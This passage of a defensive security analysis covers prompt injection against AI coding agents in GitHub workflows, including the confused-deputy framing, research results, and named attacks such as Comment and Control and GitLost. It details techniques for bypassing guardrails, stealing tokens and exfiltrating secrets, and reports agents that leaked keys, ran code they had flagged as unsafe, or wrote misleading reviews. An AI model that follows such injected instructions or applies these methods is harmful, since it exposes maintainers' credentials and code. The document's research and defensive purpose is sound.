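The experiment didn't test the system without access to any code, so it doesn't show how much worse an outsider would do against a private repository. Since all 12 projects are public, the 59.3% may be a fair guide to what a well-equipped stranger could do against a standard installation, though the flaws were already public and the model might have read about some of them.

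To test for that kind of help, the researchers renamed functions and variables, deleted the comments and moved the vulnerable files in a subset of 20 cases. The system then identified 68.3% of the paths, down from 71.7%, so it evidently relied little on memory of the original text. The result also suggests that publishing code in a hard-to-read form would offer little protection, although deeper restructuring might have made more difference.

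Attackers with the same knowledge of a system can succeed at different rates. Codex had the same repositories and underlying model as *AgentXploit*, and succeeded in 38.4% of cases. With an equally large token budget and instructions to keep going, it reached 46.3%. The extra effort therefore added about 8 points, and *AgentXploit*'s better search method added another 13.

The search also produces false leads. The researchers checked all five paths that the system reported in one project, OpenHands, and found that two were wrong. An attacker who can run a copy of the software can test the paths in private and discard the wrong ones, but an attacker facing a closed service would have to test each one live, and the owner might notice.

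### Attackers who see only the outside

Mao and colleagues gave their attacking system, AHA, much less information. It could not see the agent's private instructions. AHA practised on one set of cases and recorded explanations of why attacks worked. One explanation was that several individually harmless edits can together remove a security check. AHA then had one attempt at each new case, with no feedback.

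AHA succeeded 47.0% of the time on average across two agents (Claude Code and Codex), three models and three sets of tasks, compared with 32.8% for the best competing method. AHA also used fewer practice attempts, about 68 per setting compared with 97.

The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of access. AHA succeeded about 76% of the time on tasks where the attacker was the user and could converse with the agent, but only about 23% of the time where it could only plant text in outside content, as a stranger writing to the reviewer would. The third set of tasks mixed the two. The attacker had the same kind of knowledge throughout, so access seems to have mattered more here than anything learned in practice, though the tasks also differed.

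Some of AHA's lead over the other methods may come from the models it practised with. It used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the others generated their practice attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. All the methods used the same models for the final attempt. On the mixed set, replaying the attacks published with the benchmark worked as well as AHA. Those attacks presumably benefited from being written by people for these very cases.

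Knowledge gained from one agent can help an attacker against another. Mao and colleagues found that the agents they tested shared a core of weaknesses, though other weaknesses appeared only in particular settings. They also report that their explanations could be reused on new models and harnesses. A stranger who can't practise on the reviewer could therefore still prepare on other agents.

Human attackers can also succeed with limited information. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, most of them protected by one of the defences above or by a current model's own training. The participants collectively beat every challenge. On a selected subset, they succeeded in all cases, compared with 69% for the automated search.

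A challenge counted as beaten if any one of the hundreds of participants beat it. Participants could also watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. They lacked inside knowledge but put in a great deal of effort and had unusually good feedback, so the result is weak evidence of how well one stranger would do with a few attempts.

### Knowing what the user will ask

An attacker who plants something in a repository for a developer's coding agent to find has to guess what the developer will ask for.

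Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Payload* that knowledge of the system can raise an attacker's success a lot. They put malicious code into 20 real repositories and asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to carry out ordinary tasks in them. An attack succeeded if the agent ran the code and the code sent a planted secret to the researchers' server. They did 1,920 runs, about 480 for each task.

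| Developer's request | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Across the agents and models that the researchers compared, the agent opened the malicious file less often when running tests (72%) than when installing a project (86%). But once it had opened the file, the attack succeeded more often in test runs (51%) than in installations (26%). During installations, the agent often inspected the configuration file and sometimes warned the user about it, whereas it mostly treated test files as code to run.

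The paper describes an attacker who doesn't know the request. Yet the researchers put the malicious code in the configuration file for installations and in a test file for the other three tasks, so in effect the attacker guessed correctly every time. By a rough calculation, these matched attacks succeed 23.5% of the time on average if the four requests are equally common. The average falls to 17.2% if the attacker always uses the test file and it never runs during an installation.

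That is a modest loss, and the attacker can avoid most of it. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who can change any file and who could therefore put malicious code in both places, at some extra risk of discovery. Wide access can make up for not knowing the user's plans. A contributor who can get only one small change accepted has more reason to care what developers usually ask for.

The developer's wording made less difference, though very terse requests lowered the attacker's odds of success by roughly 29%. The paper attributes this in one place to the agent exploring the project more thoroughly and in another to the agent doing less. Its one detailed example supports the second explanation, since the agent ran fewer tests and stopped before it reached the malicious one.

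Knowing the repository's layout might help an attacker more, and anyone can see the layout of a public project. Day and colleagues hid an instruction in source files at different depths in ten repositories and asked an agent to summarise the code. The agent obeyed in 38% of runs when the file was two folders down and in 8.5% when it was four down, mainly because it opened the deeper files less often. The study varied the file's position, not the attacker's knowledge, so these figures show only how much an attacker could gain from a well-informed choice of position over a bad one.

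Their test of imitation chat markers suggests that knowing the model family can help an attacker. A plain instruction at the end of a README file worked in 2% of the runs in which the agent opened the file, while one wrapped in markers imitating the model's own worked in 20%. At the beginning of the file, the markers didn't help (6%, against 8% for plain text), so an attacker who knew the markers but not where to put them could have gained nothing. The test also doesn't show whether another model's markers would have worked as well, so the tenfold difference at the end of the file may not come entirely from knowing the right family.

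### Can an attacker probe instead?

Repeated probing can make up for a good deal of missing knowledge if the attacker already knows where to put the text. Liang and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, which supplies the locations. Their attack's success rate against agents running GPT-4.1 rose from 48.0% to 79.2% after 50 rounds of revision based on the agents' responses and a record of their actions.

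Another version of the attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, and its success rate still rose from 46.2% to 69.1%, a gain of about 23 points. Seeing what the agent had done added about 10 more points by the end. This matters for the reviewer because it posts its comments in public and its logs are often public too.

The quality of the opening attempt mattered more than either. When the researchers replaced their own collection of starting attacks with a mixture of published ones, success after 50 rounds was 49.6%, barely above where the full version had started. Their own collection contained general experience of attacking agents, organised by the kind of work the agent does, and no secrets about the targets, so an attacker can use such knowledge against any system, even one whose design is private.

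Probing helped attackers less when they had not already found an attack path. Attacks still failed in a fifth of the AgentDojo cases after 50 rounds, and in the repository tests most failures occurred before the attacking system had found anything worth trying. Codex gained only 8 points from its larger budget. An attacker who hasn't realized that AutoGPT might send its key can't refine the wording of a request for it.

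The results for MELON and AutoGPT suggest that what a maintainer can expect from keeping a design private depends on what is hidden. MELON is a defence that a language model has to apply, and keeping it secret lowered a persistent attacker's success rate by 19 points. For an unusual flaw in ordinary code, as in AutoGPT, secrecy might stop most outsiders from finding it, as long as the code stays private and nobody stumbles on the flaw.

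Publishing the harness also lets a stranger practise on a copy of the reviewer before attacking the real one. Figures from Mao and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this helps. On tasks where attackers could only plant text, replayed published attacks succeeded about 8% of the time, while AHA succeeded about 23% of the time after practising. If those rates applied to each pull request independently, the practised attacker would have a 54% chance of success with three pull requests. An attacker replaying published attacks would need nine or ten to do as well, which would give the maintainers more chances to notice.

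## What does "limited credentials" mean when a component can be steered by its inputs?

Under ordinary access control, an attacker can do roughly what their account permits, and a maintainer can find that limit by reading the list of accounts and roles. A stranger who has read everything about the pull-request reviewer still can't push to the repository from an account without write access, because GitHub checks the account's role and rejects the push.

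The list is a complete answer only if no program with wider permissions than the attacker has acts on what the attacker writes. Programs like that caused security problems long before language models existed.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own file in a system directory called SYSX, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

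The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found that it covered the file, and let the compiler overwrite the records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't block output to other directories, because users have good reasons to send it there, or to SYSX, because somebody with legitimate access might want a file there. Blocking only the billing file's name would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission.

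He concludes that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and its own permission to write in SYSX. It had no way to specify which authority it meant to use for each file. Tymshare's engineers added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rule for deciding whether a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

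Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without a capability for the billing records could not give the compiler one.

The attacker in this story had an ordinary account throughout. They needed to know one file's name and have access to a program that would use its own authority on their behalf.

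### Working out effective authority

An attacker's effective authority is everything they can cause to happen, directly or through components that act on their input. A designer can work it out in four steps:

1. List every place where the attacker can write.
2. Add every component that reads any of those places.
3. Add everything those components may do, including the places where they can write.
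4. Go back to step 2 with the longer list, and stop when nothing new appears.

Let $W_0$ be the places where the attacker can write with their own account. For each component $c$, let $\text{in}(c)$ be the places it reads and $\text{out}(c)$ the places it may write. Each round then gives

$$W_{k+1} = W_k \cup \bigcup_{c\,:\,\text{in}(c)\cap W_k \neq \varnothing} \text{out}(c)$$

The list eventually stops growing because a system has a finite number of places. The designer can use the same search to find which secrets the attacker can learn. The attacker can learn a secret if a component they can steer reads it and can pass it, directly or through other components, to somewhere the attacker can look. If the secret is a credential, the designer adds whatever it permits to the list and continues the search.

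Suppose an organisation uses an agent to answer issues in a public repository. The agent's token can also read the organisation's private repositories, and one of its tools posts public comments. An outsider can only open an issue.

| Step | What the outsider can now cause | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A new issue | Anyone with an account can open one |
| 1 | Actions by the agent | The agent reads issues |
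| 2 | The agent reads a private file | Its token permits this |
| 3 | A public comment contains the file | The comment tool accepts any text |
| 4 | The outsider reads the file | Anyone can read public comments |

The outsider never holds the token. GitHub would reject a direct request from them for the private file, but it would allow one from the agent, which has permission to read the file and post comments.

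The outsider might use this access to gain more. If the private file contains the password to a cloud account, the outsider has a credential and no longer needs the agent. A second agent might obey comments only from accounts with a role in the project. If the first agent's account has such a role, the outsider can get the first agent to post instructions to the second under a trusted name.

As a worst case, the search assumes that a steered component will do anything its permissions allow. GitHub makes the same assumption about Agentic Workflows, its feature for running AI agents in response to events in a repository. GitHub's *Security Architecture* considers an adversary who can make components behave "arbitrarily within the privileges granted to them". *Under the hood* (2026) adds that GitHub expects agents to misuse legitimate channels as well as unintended ones.

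For ordinary code this can overstate the danger. A program that counts the words in an issue reads the attacker's text, but the attacker can influence only the number it produces. An engineer can read the program and remove the other actions from the list.

### What a language model changes

Nobody can read a language model's weights and list the actions a given text might trigger. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) explains that security models usually assume code enforces trust boundaries, but an agent's trust boundaries depend partly on the model's behaviour.

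The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites that use databases. A carelessly written program pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the database runs the input as part of the command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command.

InfoQ quotes a reader who argues that prompt injection is unavoidable because user input is meant to be an instruction. A developer's request to their own agent is meant that way, but this is less clear for an issue filed by a stranger, which the maintainers may want the agent to treat only as information. The model still receives both through the same channel, and an agent that fixes bugs is useful only if a bug report can change what it does.

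An agent that answers strangers' issues lets untrusted text influence almost everything it does, which conflicts with the usual way of ruling out confused deputies. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gives the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks. It relates that definition to information-flow integrity, which broadly requires that untrusted input doesn't influence trusted results.

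Capabilities also help less when a model chooses which one to use. Hardy's compiler would be coded to always use its own capability for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output. If an agent holds one capability for public files and another for private ones, its model chooses between them, and the outsider's text can affect that choice.

How often it does so is a matter of probability. Suppose an injection in an issue works 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is

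$$1-(1-0.02)^{100} \approx 0.87$$

The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once passes 50% at the 35th attempt. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 attempts, the maintainers would need to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.05%, or one in 1,950.

A longer path is harder for the attacker. If they have to steer two models in a row, and steering each one works 2% of the time independently of the other, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.04%, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeds with probability 3.9%. Effective authority is the limit of what an attacker might achieve, but outcomes within that limit can have very different odds.

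The 87% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose one wording in ten works 20% of the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is still 2%, and an attacker who tries 100 different wordings still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who sends a single wording 100 times has only about a 10% chance, because nine wordings in ten never work.

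An attacker who learns from failures, as was possible with the issue assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested, can succeed more often than the formula predicts. If maintainers notice the attempts and block the attacker after ten, the chance of success falls to 18%, at least until the attacker opens another account.

### Three demonstrated attacks

Researchers demonstrated the following three attacks on repositories or test systems set up for the purpose, so none of them harmed a real victim.

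| Case | Entry point | Authority borrowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control (April 2026) | Pull requests, issues and comments | Secrets available to the agent's job | Three companies' agents revealed keys or tokens |
| GitLost (July 2026) | An issue in a public repository | Read access to a private repository | The agent published a private file |
| Penetration test of an issue assistant (2025) | An issue that a repository owner tags | The assistant's access to its own servers | Testers ran commands there and reached copies of other repositories |

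### Borrowing a job's secrets

Security researcher Aonan Guan named his attack Comment and Control after "command and control", the channel intruders normally use to direct hijacked machines. In Guan's attack, that channel was GitHub. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account.

Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's component for checking pull requests. The harness put the pull request's title straight into the prompt, set no limit on the model's tools, and passed on every secret in the job's environment. When Guan wrote instructions in a title, the agent ran commands that revealed its API key and repository token, and the harness posted both in a comment as a security finding. They also appeared in the job's log, where few maintainers would look.

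With Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, he then tested Google's Gemini CLI Action. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the researchers used an issue title and a series of comments to get past its guardrails, and the agent published its own API key.

GitHub's Copilot agent had three extra protections written in ordinary code. One removed secrets from the environment in which the agent ran commands, but other processes on the same machine still had them, and the agent could inspect those processes. Another scanned the agent's changes for tokens before publication, but it looked for their usual format, so it missed an encoded copy. A firewall limited outgoing connections, but it had to allow connections to GitHub, where the agent delivers its work. Guan's injection sent out four credentials in a pull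 request.

The text of an issue couldn't change how any of these protections worked. They failed because the agent's remaining permissions let it bypass them. A search for effective authority would have found that bypass if the designers had counted the other processes among the places the agent could read.

An outsider can't use these attacks against every project. The attack on Claude works only where the maintainers have chosen to give secrets to jobs that start from a fork. The Copilot attack requires someone in the project to assign the issue to the agent. Guan hid the instructions in a comment that GitHub doesn't display, so this person would see only a harmless request.

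### Borrowing access to private repositories

Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack that matches the worked example almost exactly. Noma Labs, the research arm of Noma Security, attacked one of GitHub's Agentic Workflows. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue, and it could post comments and read other public and private repositories in the organisation.

Noma opened an issue that looked like a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, and the agent then posted the README files of a public and a private repository in a public comment. The issue also targeted a third repository, but SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) says that one was public and had no README. The test therefore leaked only one private file, which Noma had put in the private repository for that purpose, though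 the agent could presumably have read more.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Copilot refused the injected instruction but followed it when it came after the word "Additionally". According to Noma, the word made the instruction look like part of a task already under way. That is plausible, but Noma had tried repeated variations, and a model can respond differently to the same text. Without success rates for both wordings, it's hard to tell how much the word mattered.

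The attack also depended on how Noma had configured the workflow. The token GitHub creates for a job normally covers only that job's repository, so an agent can read a private repository elsewhere in the organisation only if someone supplies a broader credential. Expert Insights describes an "over-permissioned workflow" rather than a lack of defences. An organisation that had kept the narrow token wouldn't have lost the private file this way, regardless of the text in the issue.

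Another setting controls who may start the workflow. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, only users with write access or higher can do so by default, and maintainers of public repositories should take care before opening it to everyone. But in Noma's test, an automation assigned the issue. If the workflow checks the assigning account, the check can pass even though an outsider wrote the text. The workflow would then be much like Hardy's compiler, with a trusted account starting it and an untrusted one supplying the input.

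GitHub also documents a filter that hides less trusted content from the agent. For public repositories its default level is "approved". Its default range of repositories is "all", but GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the filter can only narrow what the workflow's tokens already allow. Levi's list of the workflow's settings doesn't include the filter, so GitLost is weak evidence about how a workflow with the filter on would behave.

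Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted by InfoQ, advises organisations to treat private repositories that an agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public". The advice is sound for an agent that also reads strangers' text and can publish. An attacker has more to do if the agent reads only issues written by the organisation's staff, or can't write anywhere an outsider can see.

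### Borrowing the machine

In their penetration test of the issue assistant, Eykholt and colleagues considered a contributor who could read the code and open issues but not change anything. The contributor had to wait for a repository owner to tag the issue, and could hide instructions from the owner in an empty link.

When an error report in an issue contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report. A contributor could therefore invent an error and get the assistant to edit its working copy of the repository to match. These edits didn't change the real repository directly, but they shaped the fix that the assistant proposed. An owner who accepted that fix would complete the attack with their own permissions, so the owner is also a component that reads the attacker's text.

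The assistant could also run commands from an approved list. The developers had left out commands they considered dangerous, but some of the approved ones could start other programs. The testers used those commands to run programs of their choice on the assistant's server and connect it to their own machine. From there they could reach cloud storage that held copies of repositories from other projects using the assistant. Someone who could only open an issue in one repository could therefore reach files in repositories they had never written to.

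Monitoring didn't flag the intrusion. The commands came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address, so the attacker's actions appeared in the logs as the assistant's. The testers worked on a separate copy of the system, so their result is limited evidence about detection in the live service, although the developers had relied on the same kind of monitoring.

In a second test, the attacker was a customer with a legitimate account on a platform for building agents, and could supply code for new tools. The platform ran this code in a poorly isolated container that held certificates and details of internal services, and data from one session could remain for the next. When the testers asked the model to write code that would open a connection to their machine, it identified the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. They could also use the platform's authority without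 steering the model, by running a custom tool directly.

An attacker can also use a developer's permissions without any access to the developer's projects. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a demonstration in which the attacker only publishes a repository. A developer asks a coding agent to set it up. The software is designed to fail and recommend a command, which the agent runs, fetching hostile code from elsewhere. The attacker then controls a session on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions and can use any credentials stored there.

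### What the vendors changed

A vendor can respond to such an attack by limiting what the agent can do or by making it less likely to obey the attacker. Only the first reduces the attacker's effective authority, and most of the early changes did little to limit what the agent could do.

Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added instructions to Gemini's system prompt but had not changed its tools. This may make attacks succeed less often, but the same outcomes are still possible. Anthropic rated its own flaw 9.4 out of 10 and blocked the command that had exposed the secrets. It also said that the component "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and updated the documentation. Guan argues that the agent could get the same secrets with another command, though he didn't attempt a full attack after the change.

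GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. It reopened the case after he showed how the filter worked, which he had learned by reverse-engineering the published program. GitHub then called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation". Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that GitHub's plans from March include a firewall for outgoing connections and secrets with a narrower scope, which would reduce what an attacker could reach.

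Anthropic paid Guan and his colleagues $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid $1,337. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of them published an advisory or listed the flaw in the public vulnerability catalogue, so people running older versions had no notice of the risk. Disclosure had partly improved by August, when researchers showed that a single malicious issue could compromise agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that all three companies released mitigations and that Anthropic's flaw received a catalogue entry.

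For GitLost, Noma suggested that GitHub's documentation warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. When The Next Web published *‘GitLost’*, GitHub hadn't added the warning or answered questions from The Register, another news site, though its existing guidance already recommended minimal permissions.

The developers of the issue assistant had relied on the owner's approval. They told the testers that users who tag an issue "are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". That rule would be reasonable if owners could see what they were approving. An owner who can't see the hidden text has agreed to have a bug looked into, not to let a stranger run commands.

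### The same failure without a model

Conventional automation can be a confused deputy too. In June 2026 the security company Novee described Cordyceps, a pattern of weak workflows that could go wrong without a language model. Novee's researchers had found the pattern in about 1% of the prominent repositories they scanned.

In a typical case, a stranger's pull request or comment starts a job with few permissions, which leaves behind a file or other result. A later job with many permissions picks up that result and treats it as trusted because it came from the project's own automation. Hackread's *‘Cordyceps’ CI/CD Flaw Exposes Microsoft, Google, Apache Repos to Pipeline Hijacking* explains that standard scanners miss the problem because they examine one file at a time. SecurityWeek's *Exploitable CI/CD Vulnerabilities Expose Millions of Repositories to Hijacking* quotes Novee as saying that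 the flaw "exists only in the composition". Repeating the search for effective authority until nothing new appears is meant to find this kind of flaw.

The borrowed authority could be very large. In Microsoft's Azure Sentinel, a stranger could comment on a pull request and get a key that never expired and allowed changes to security content for customers. One pull request to a Google repository of sample agents could make its author an owner of the associated cloud project. Novee also confirmed flaws in projects from Apache, Cloudflare and the Python Software Foundation. Hackread reports that all the flaws Novee tested have since been fixed.

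Novee's scan of prominent projects flagged 654 repositories, and the company confirmed that more than 300 were fully exploitable. The claim that millions are exposed is an extrapolation, based on the argument that AI coding tools keep reproducing the same insecure patterns when they write workflow files. That is plausible, but the scan didn't measure it.

An input that exploits a flaw in ordinary code will usually work every time, while an attack on a model might take 100 attempts. But an engineer who finds the faulty line of code can remove the flaw completely, whereas better instructions or training for a model may only reduce a 2% success rate to a smaller one.

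### What a "no credentials" assumption rules out

Several accounts of GitLost and Cordyceps describe an attacker without credentials. Both attacks require a GitHub account, which anyone can create for free, so the phrase can only mean that the attacker has no role in the project and no stolen token.

For the pull-request reviewer, that assumption has the following consequences.

| What the stranger wants to do | Does "no credentials" rule it out? |
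|---|---|
| Push a change or edit the workflow from their own account | Yes, because GitHub checks the account's role |
| Use a token stolen before the attack | Yes, by definition |
| Make the agent post a false approval | No, because the agent may post comments |
| Make the agent change a file | Only if its tools or token can't write files |
| Obtain the agent's token | Only if the agent can't read it, or can't pass it to anyone outside |

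The first two rows are useful because they exclude campaigns such as GhostAction, which began with stolen accounts, and so leave the maintainers far fewer attacks to study. In the other three rows, the answer depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on the stranger's own account.

The reviewer's comments can have effects beyond its own permissions. If the maintainers merge whatever the reviewer approves, a false approval leads a maintainer with full permissions to merge the stranger's code into the project. The maintainers therefore need to include themselves in the search, along with any other automation that acts on the reviewer's comments.

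The assumption also describes only the start of an attack, as the theft of Trivy's token showed. If the reviewer's token can leak, the maintainers have to work out what a stranger could do with it without the harness's limits on the agent's tools.

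## Which controls hold against an attacker who knows the design?

A control holds against an informed attacker if reading its code and settings doesn't help them get past it. GitHub's check on an account's role before a push meets this standard, but the adaptive attacks on model-level defences showed that a sentence in the prompt asking the model to ignore instructions in a pull request does not.

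*GitInject* comes closest to testing such controls on agents like the pull-request reviewer. For each run, the researchers created a public repository, installed a real workflow and submitted the attack as a pull request, issue or comment. They then checked the outcome, mostly through GitHub's interface. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and found at least one serious weakness in every provider's agent as configured for the test.

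The researchers repeated some of the attacks in three simulated benchmarks, which missed most of the successes seen in real workflows. Of 14 combinations of attack, model and task that succeeded on GitHub, AgentDojo predicted failure for 10, and the other two benchmarks predicted failure for all 14. The simulated machines lacked details of the real ones, such as the stored copy of the repository token.

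### A stranger's file becomes trusted instructions

Maintainers use agent configuration files, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md, to tell a model the project's conventions. The harness loads these files before the model sees the task and gives them more authority than the text under review. Anthropic's workflow component, for example, instructs the model to always read and follow CLAUDE.md.

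A stranger's unmerged pull request can therefore include a configuration file that the harness loads as if the maintainers had written it. The model then reviews the pull request under instructions from the person who submitted it.

In some tests, the configuration file contained an instruction to find a stored credential and include it in the review. In others, the attacker wanted a favourable review of flawed code. One pull request added a module to protect a website against forged requests, but the way it compared secret values let an attacker use response times to work out how much of a guess was correct. The configuration file claimed that a separate team reviewed such comparisons, so Claude left them out of its review and reported only unrelated problems. When the researchers left the file out, Claude flagged the flaw.

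Security advice for workflows usually recommends the `pull_request` trigger, to stop a stranger's code from running with the project's privileges. The trigger gives less protection when a model acts on the stranger's words, and it does not prevent a misleading review. It did protect Google's API key, which the researchers could steal only after they switched to `pull_request_target`. Google documents that option with a security warning, so the theft is evidence only about projects that have made the same change.

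### What the attacker has to know

The attacker model in *GitInject* describes access and credentials in detail. The attacker can submit content through public interfaces, but can't push to the main branch, read secrets or act as an administrator. The attacker model doesn't describe what the attacker knows, although the attacks depend on that knowledge.

An attacker must know which file the harness loads, because instructions in CLAUDE.md do nothing if the agent reads GEMINI.md. To steal the repository token, they must know where the workflow stored it, which differed between the agents. To steal Google's key, they must also know that the harness removes it from the commands the agent runs but keeps it in the memory of the program that started them.

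A stranger can learn all of this from published code. The researchers' own tool for refining attacks also used public information, reconstructing the agent's prompt from the workflow file. The attacker in *GitInject* has therefore read everything public, and a maintainer should judge the countermeasures against that attacker. Moving the token to a less obvious file would only delay the attacker until they read the new code, while removing it from the machine would stop them from stealing it there however much they read.

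### The same attack through two channels

The researchers also delivered the same two attacks, one on a credential and one on the review, through the pull request's description instead of the configuration file. The table shows how many succeeded with each model.

| Model | Configuration file | Pull request description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
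| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2 | 0 |

Seven models followed the configuration file, which gives fourteen comparisons. In ten of them, the attack failed when it came through the pull request description. The model and workflow were the same in each comparison, so the difference must come from how the harness presents the text. Training a model to treat pull request descriptions as untrusted doesn't help if the harness presents a stranger's text as the maintainers' own.

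Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks in workflows where older models followed the attacker's instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused when hackerbot-claw tried the same method. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the newest Gemini in the test, followed the instructions in both attacks. A maintainer therefore can't count on the next model to resist them, and two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend.

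The researchers ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub it always succeeded either every time or never. Five failures don't show that a model is safe. By the method *GitInject* uses, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval after $n$ failures and no successes is

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For $n=5$, the upper limit is about 43%. If an attack really succeeded that often, a stranger would have about an 82% chance of success within three pull requests. The upper limit would fall below 5% only after 73 failures in a row.

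Ten reworded versions of each attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same pattern, with every version succeeding through the configuration file and failing through the description. This makes it less likely that the result depended on one particular wording, although ten failures alone are still compatible with a success rate of up to 28%.

When the researchers ran Claude Code on GitLab and Hugging Face, attacks through the configuration file also succeeded every time. Attacks through the description failed on GitLab, but on Hugging Face the token theft succeeded in all five runs and the misleading review in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate the maintainers' instructions from the stranger's text, but they didn't inspect it.

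### What the countermeasures stopped

The researchers then tested controls in the workflow against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also ran five ordinary review tasks to see how useful the agent remained.

| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9/9 | 5/5 |
| Don't store the repository token | 6/9 | 5/5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5/9 | 4/5 |
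| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3/9 | 4/5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9/9 | 4/5 |
| Inexpensive combination: no stored token, restricted tools, no Markdown files | 2/9 | 4/5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0/9 | 4/5 |
| Inexpensive combination and trusted authors only | 0/9 | 3/5 |

These fractions count kinds of attack and don't estimate how often a real attacker would succeed. The usefulness score covers only five ordinary tasks, so one failure lowers it by 20 percentage points.

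Not storing the token takes a one-line change and had no drawbacks in the test, so it makes sense for any project whose later steps don't need the stored copy. It stopped three attacks. Google's API key was still exposed because the workflow keeps that key elsewhere.

Removing Markdown files stopped six attacks because it deletes the stranger's configuration file before the harness loads it. It also hides legitimate changes to documentation. An attacker who knows about the filter would look for a configuration format it misses. Gemini's harness loads custom commands from another type of file, and Anthropic's component supports custom tools written in two programming languages. The researchers didn't test either of these. Providers keep adding such formats, so maintainers who block files by name have to update their list with every release. Loading configuration only from the main branch would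 make the list unnecessary, if the harness allows it.

The table also suggests that restricting tools added little to the inexpensive combination, because the other two controls alone should let the same two attacks through. Restricting tools could still help against a configuration file that the Markdown filter misses.

The two remaining attacks were a misleading pull request description and an attempt to run up the owner's bill with very long text. The second cost the owner up to $1.11 per pull request, or about $111 for a hundred. Maintainers can reduce that cost with a size cap and a spending limit.

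Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders. It also keeps the agent from handling outsiders' useful contributions, so the loss depends on how many of those a project receives. A project that set up the agent mainly to handle strangers' pull requests could lose most of the agent's value. An attacker with a stolen account, as in GhostAction, would pass the check.

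The author check also doesn't stop a malicious configuration file that the project has already accepted. *GitInject* cites AIShellJack, a set of 314 attacks hidden in rules files from a public collection. These attacks got the coding assistants Copilot and Cursor to run malicious commands in up to 84% of cases. Developers copy these files from one another. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) studied 6,145 agent configuration files in public repositories and found that 10.1% were exact duplicates across independent repositories. About three-quarters of the duplicate pairs spanned different organisations. A malicious template could therefore reach many projects without a suspicious pull request to any of them.

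Another attack put instructions in a test's error message to move a release label onto unreviewed code. An agent that repairs failed tests followed them in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but it never started when the attack came from an outsider's fork. The workflow checks for information about the pull request that GitHub doesn't supply for forks. Knowing this wouldn't help the outsider, because the wording of the message can't affect the check.

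### Why manipulated judgement survives

Four of the nine attacks targeted the agent's judgement, and all four still worked despite the restriction on tools. The agent needs only permission to post reviews to post a misleading one. It doesn't have to read a secret, run a command or contact a new server, so controls on those actions don't prevent this.

The harm in these attacks is that a review leaves out a security flaw. Ordinary code can search a comment for a token and delete it, but to detect this omission it would have to find the flaw itself. The researchers had the same difficulty scoring the attacks. They could check for token thefts by inspecting the repository automatically, but for omitted flaws they used a language model as the judge and then checked every reported verdict by hand.

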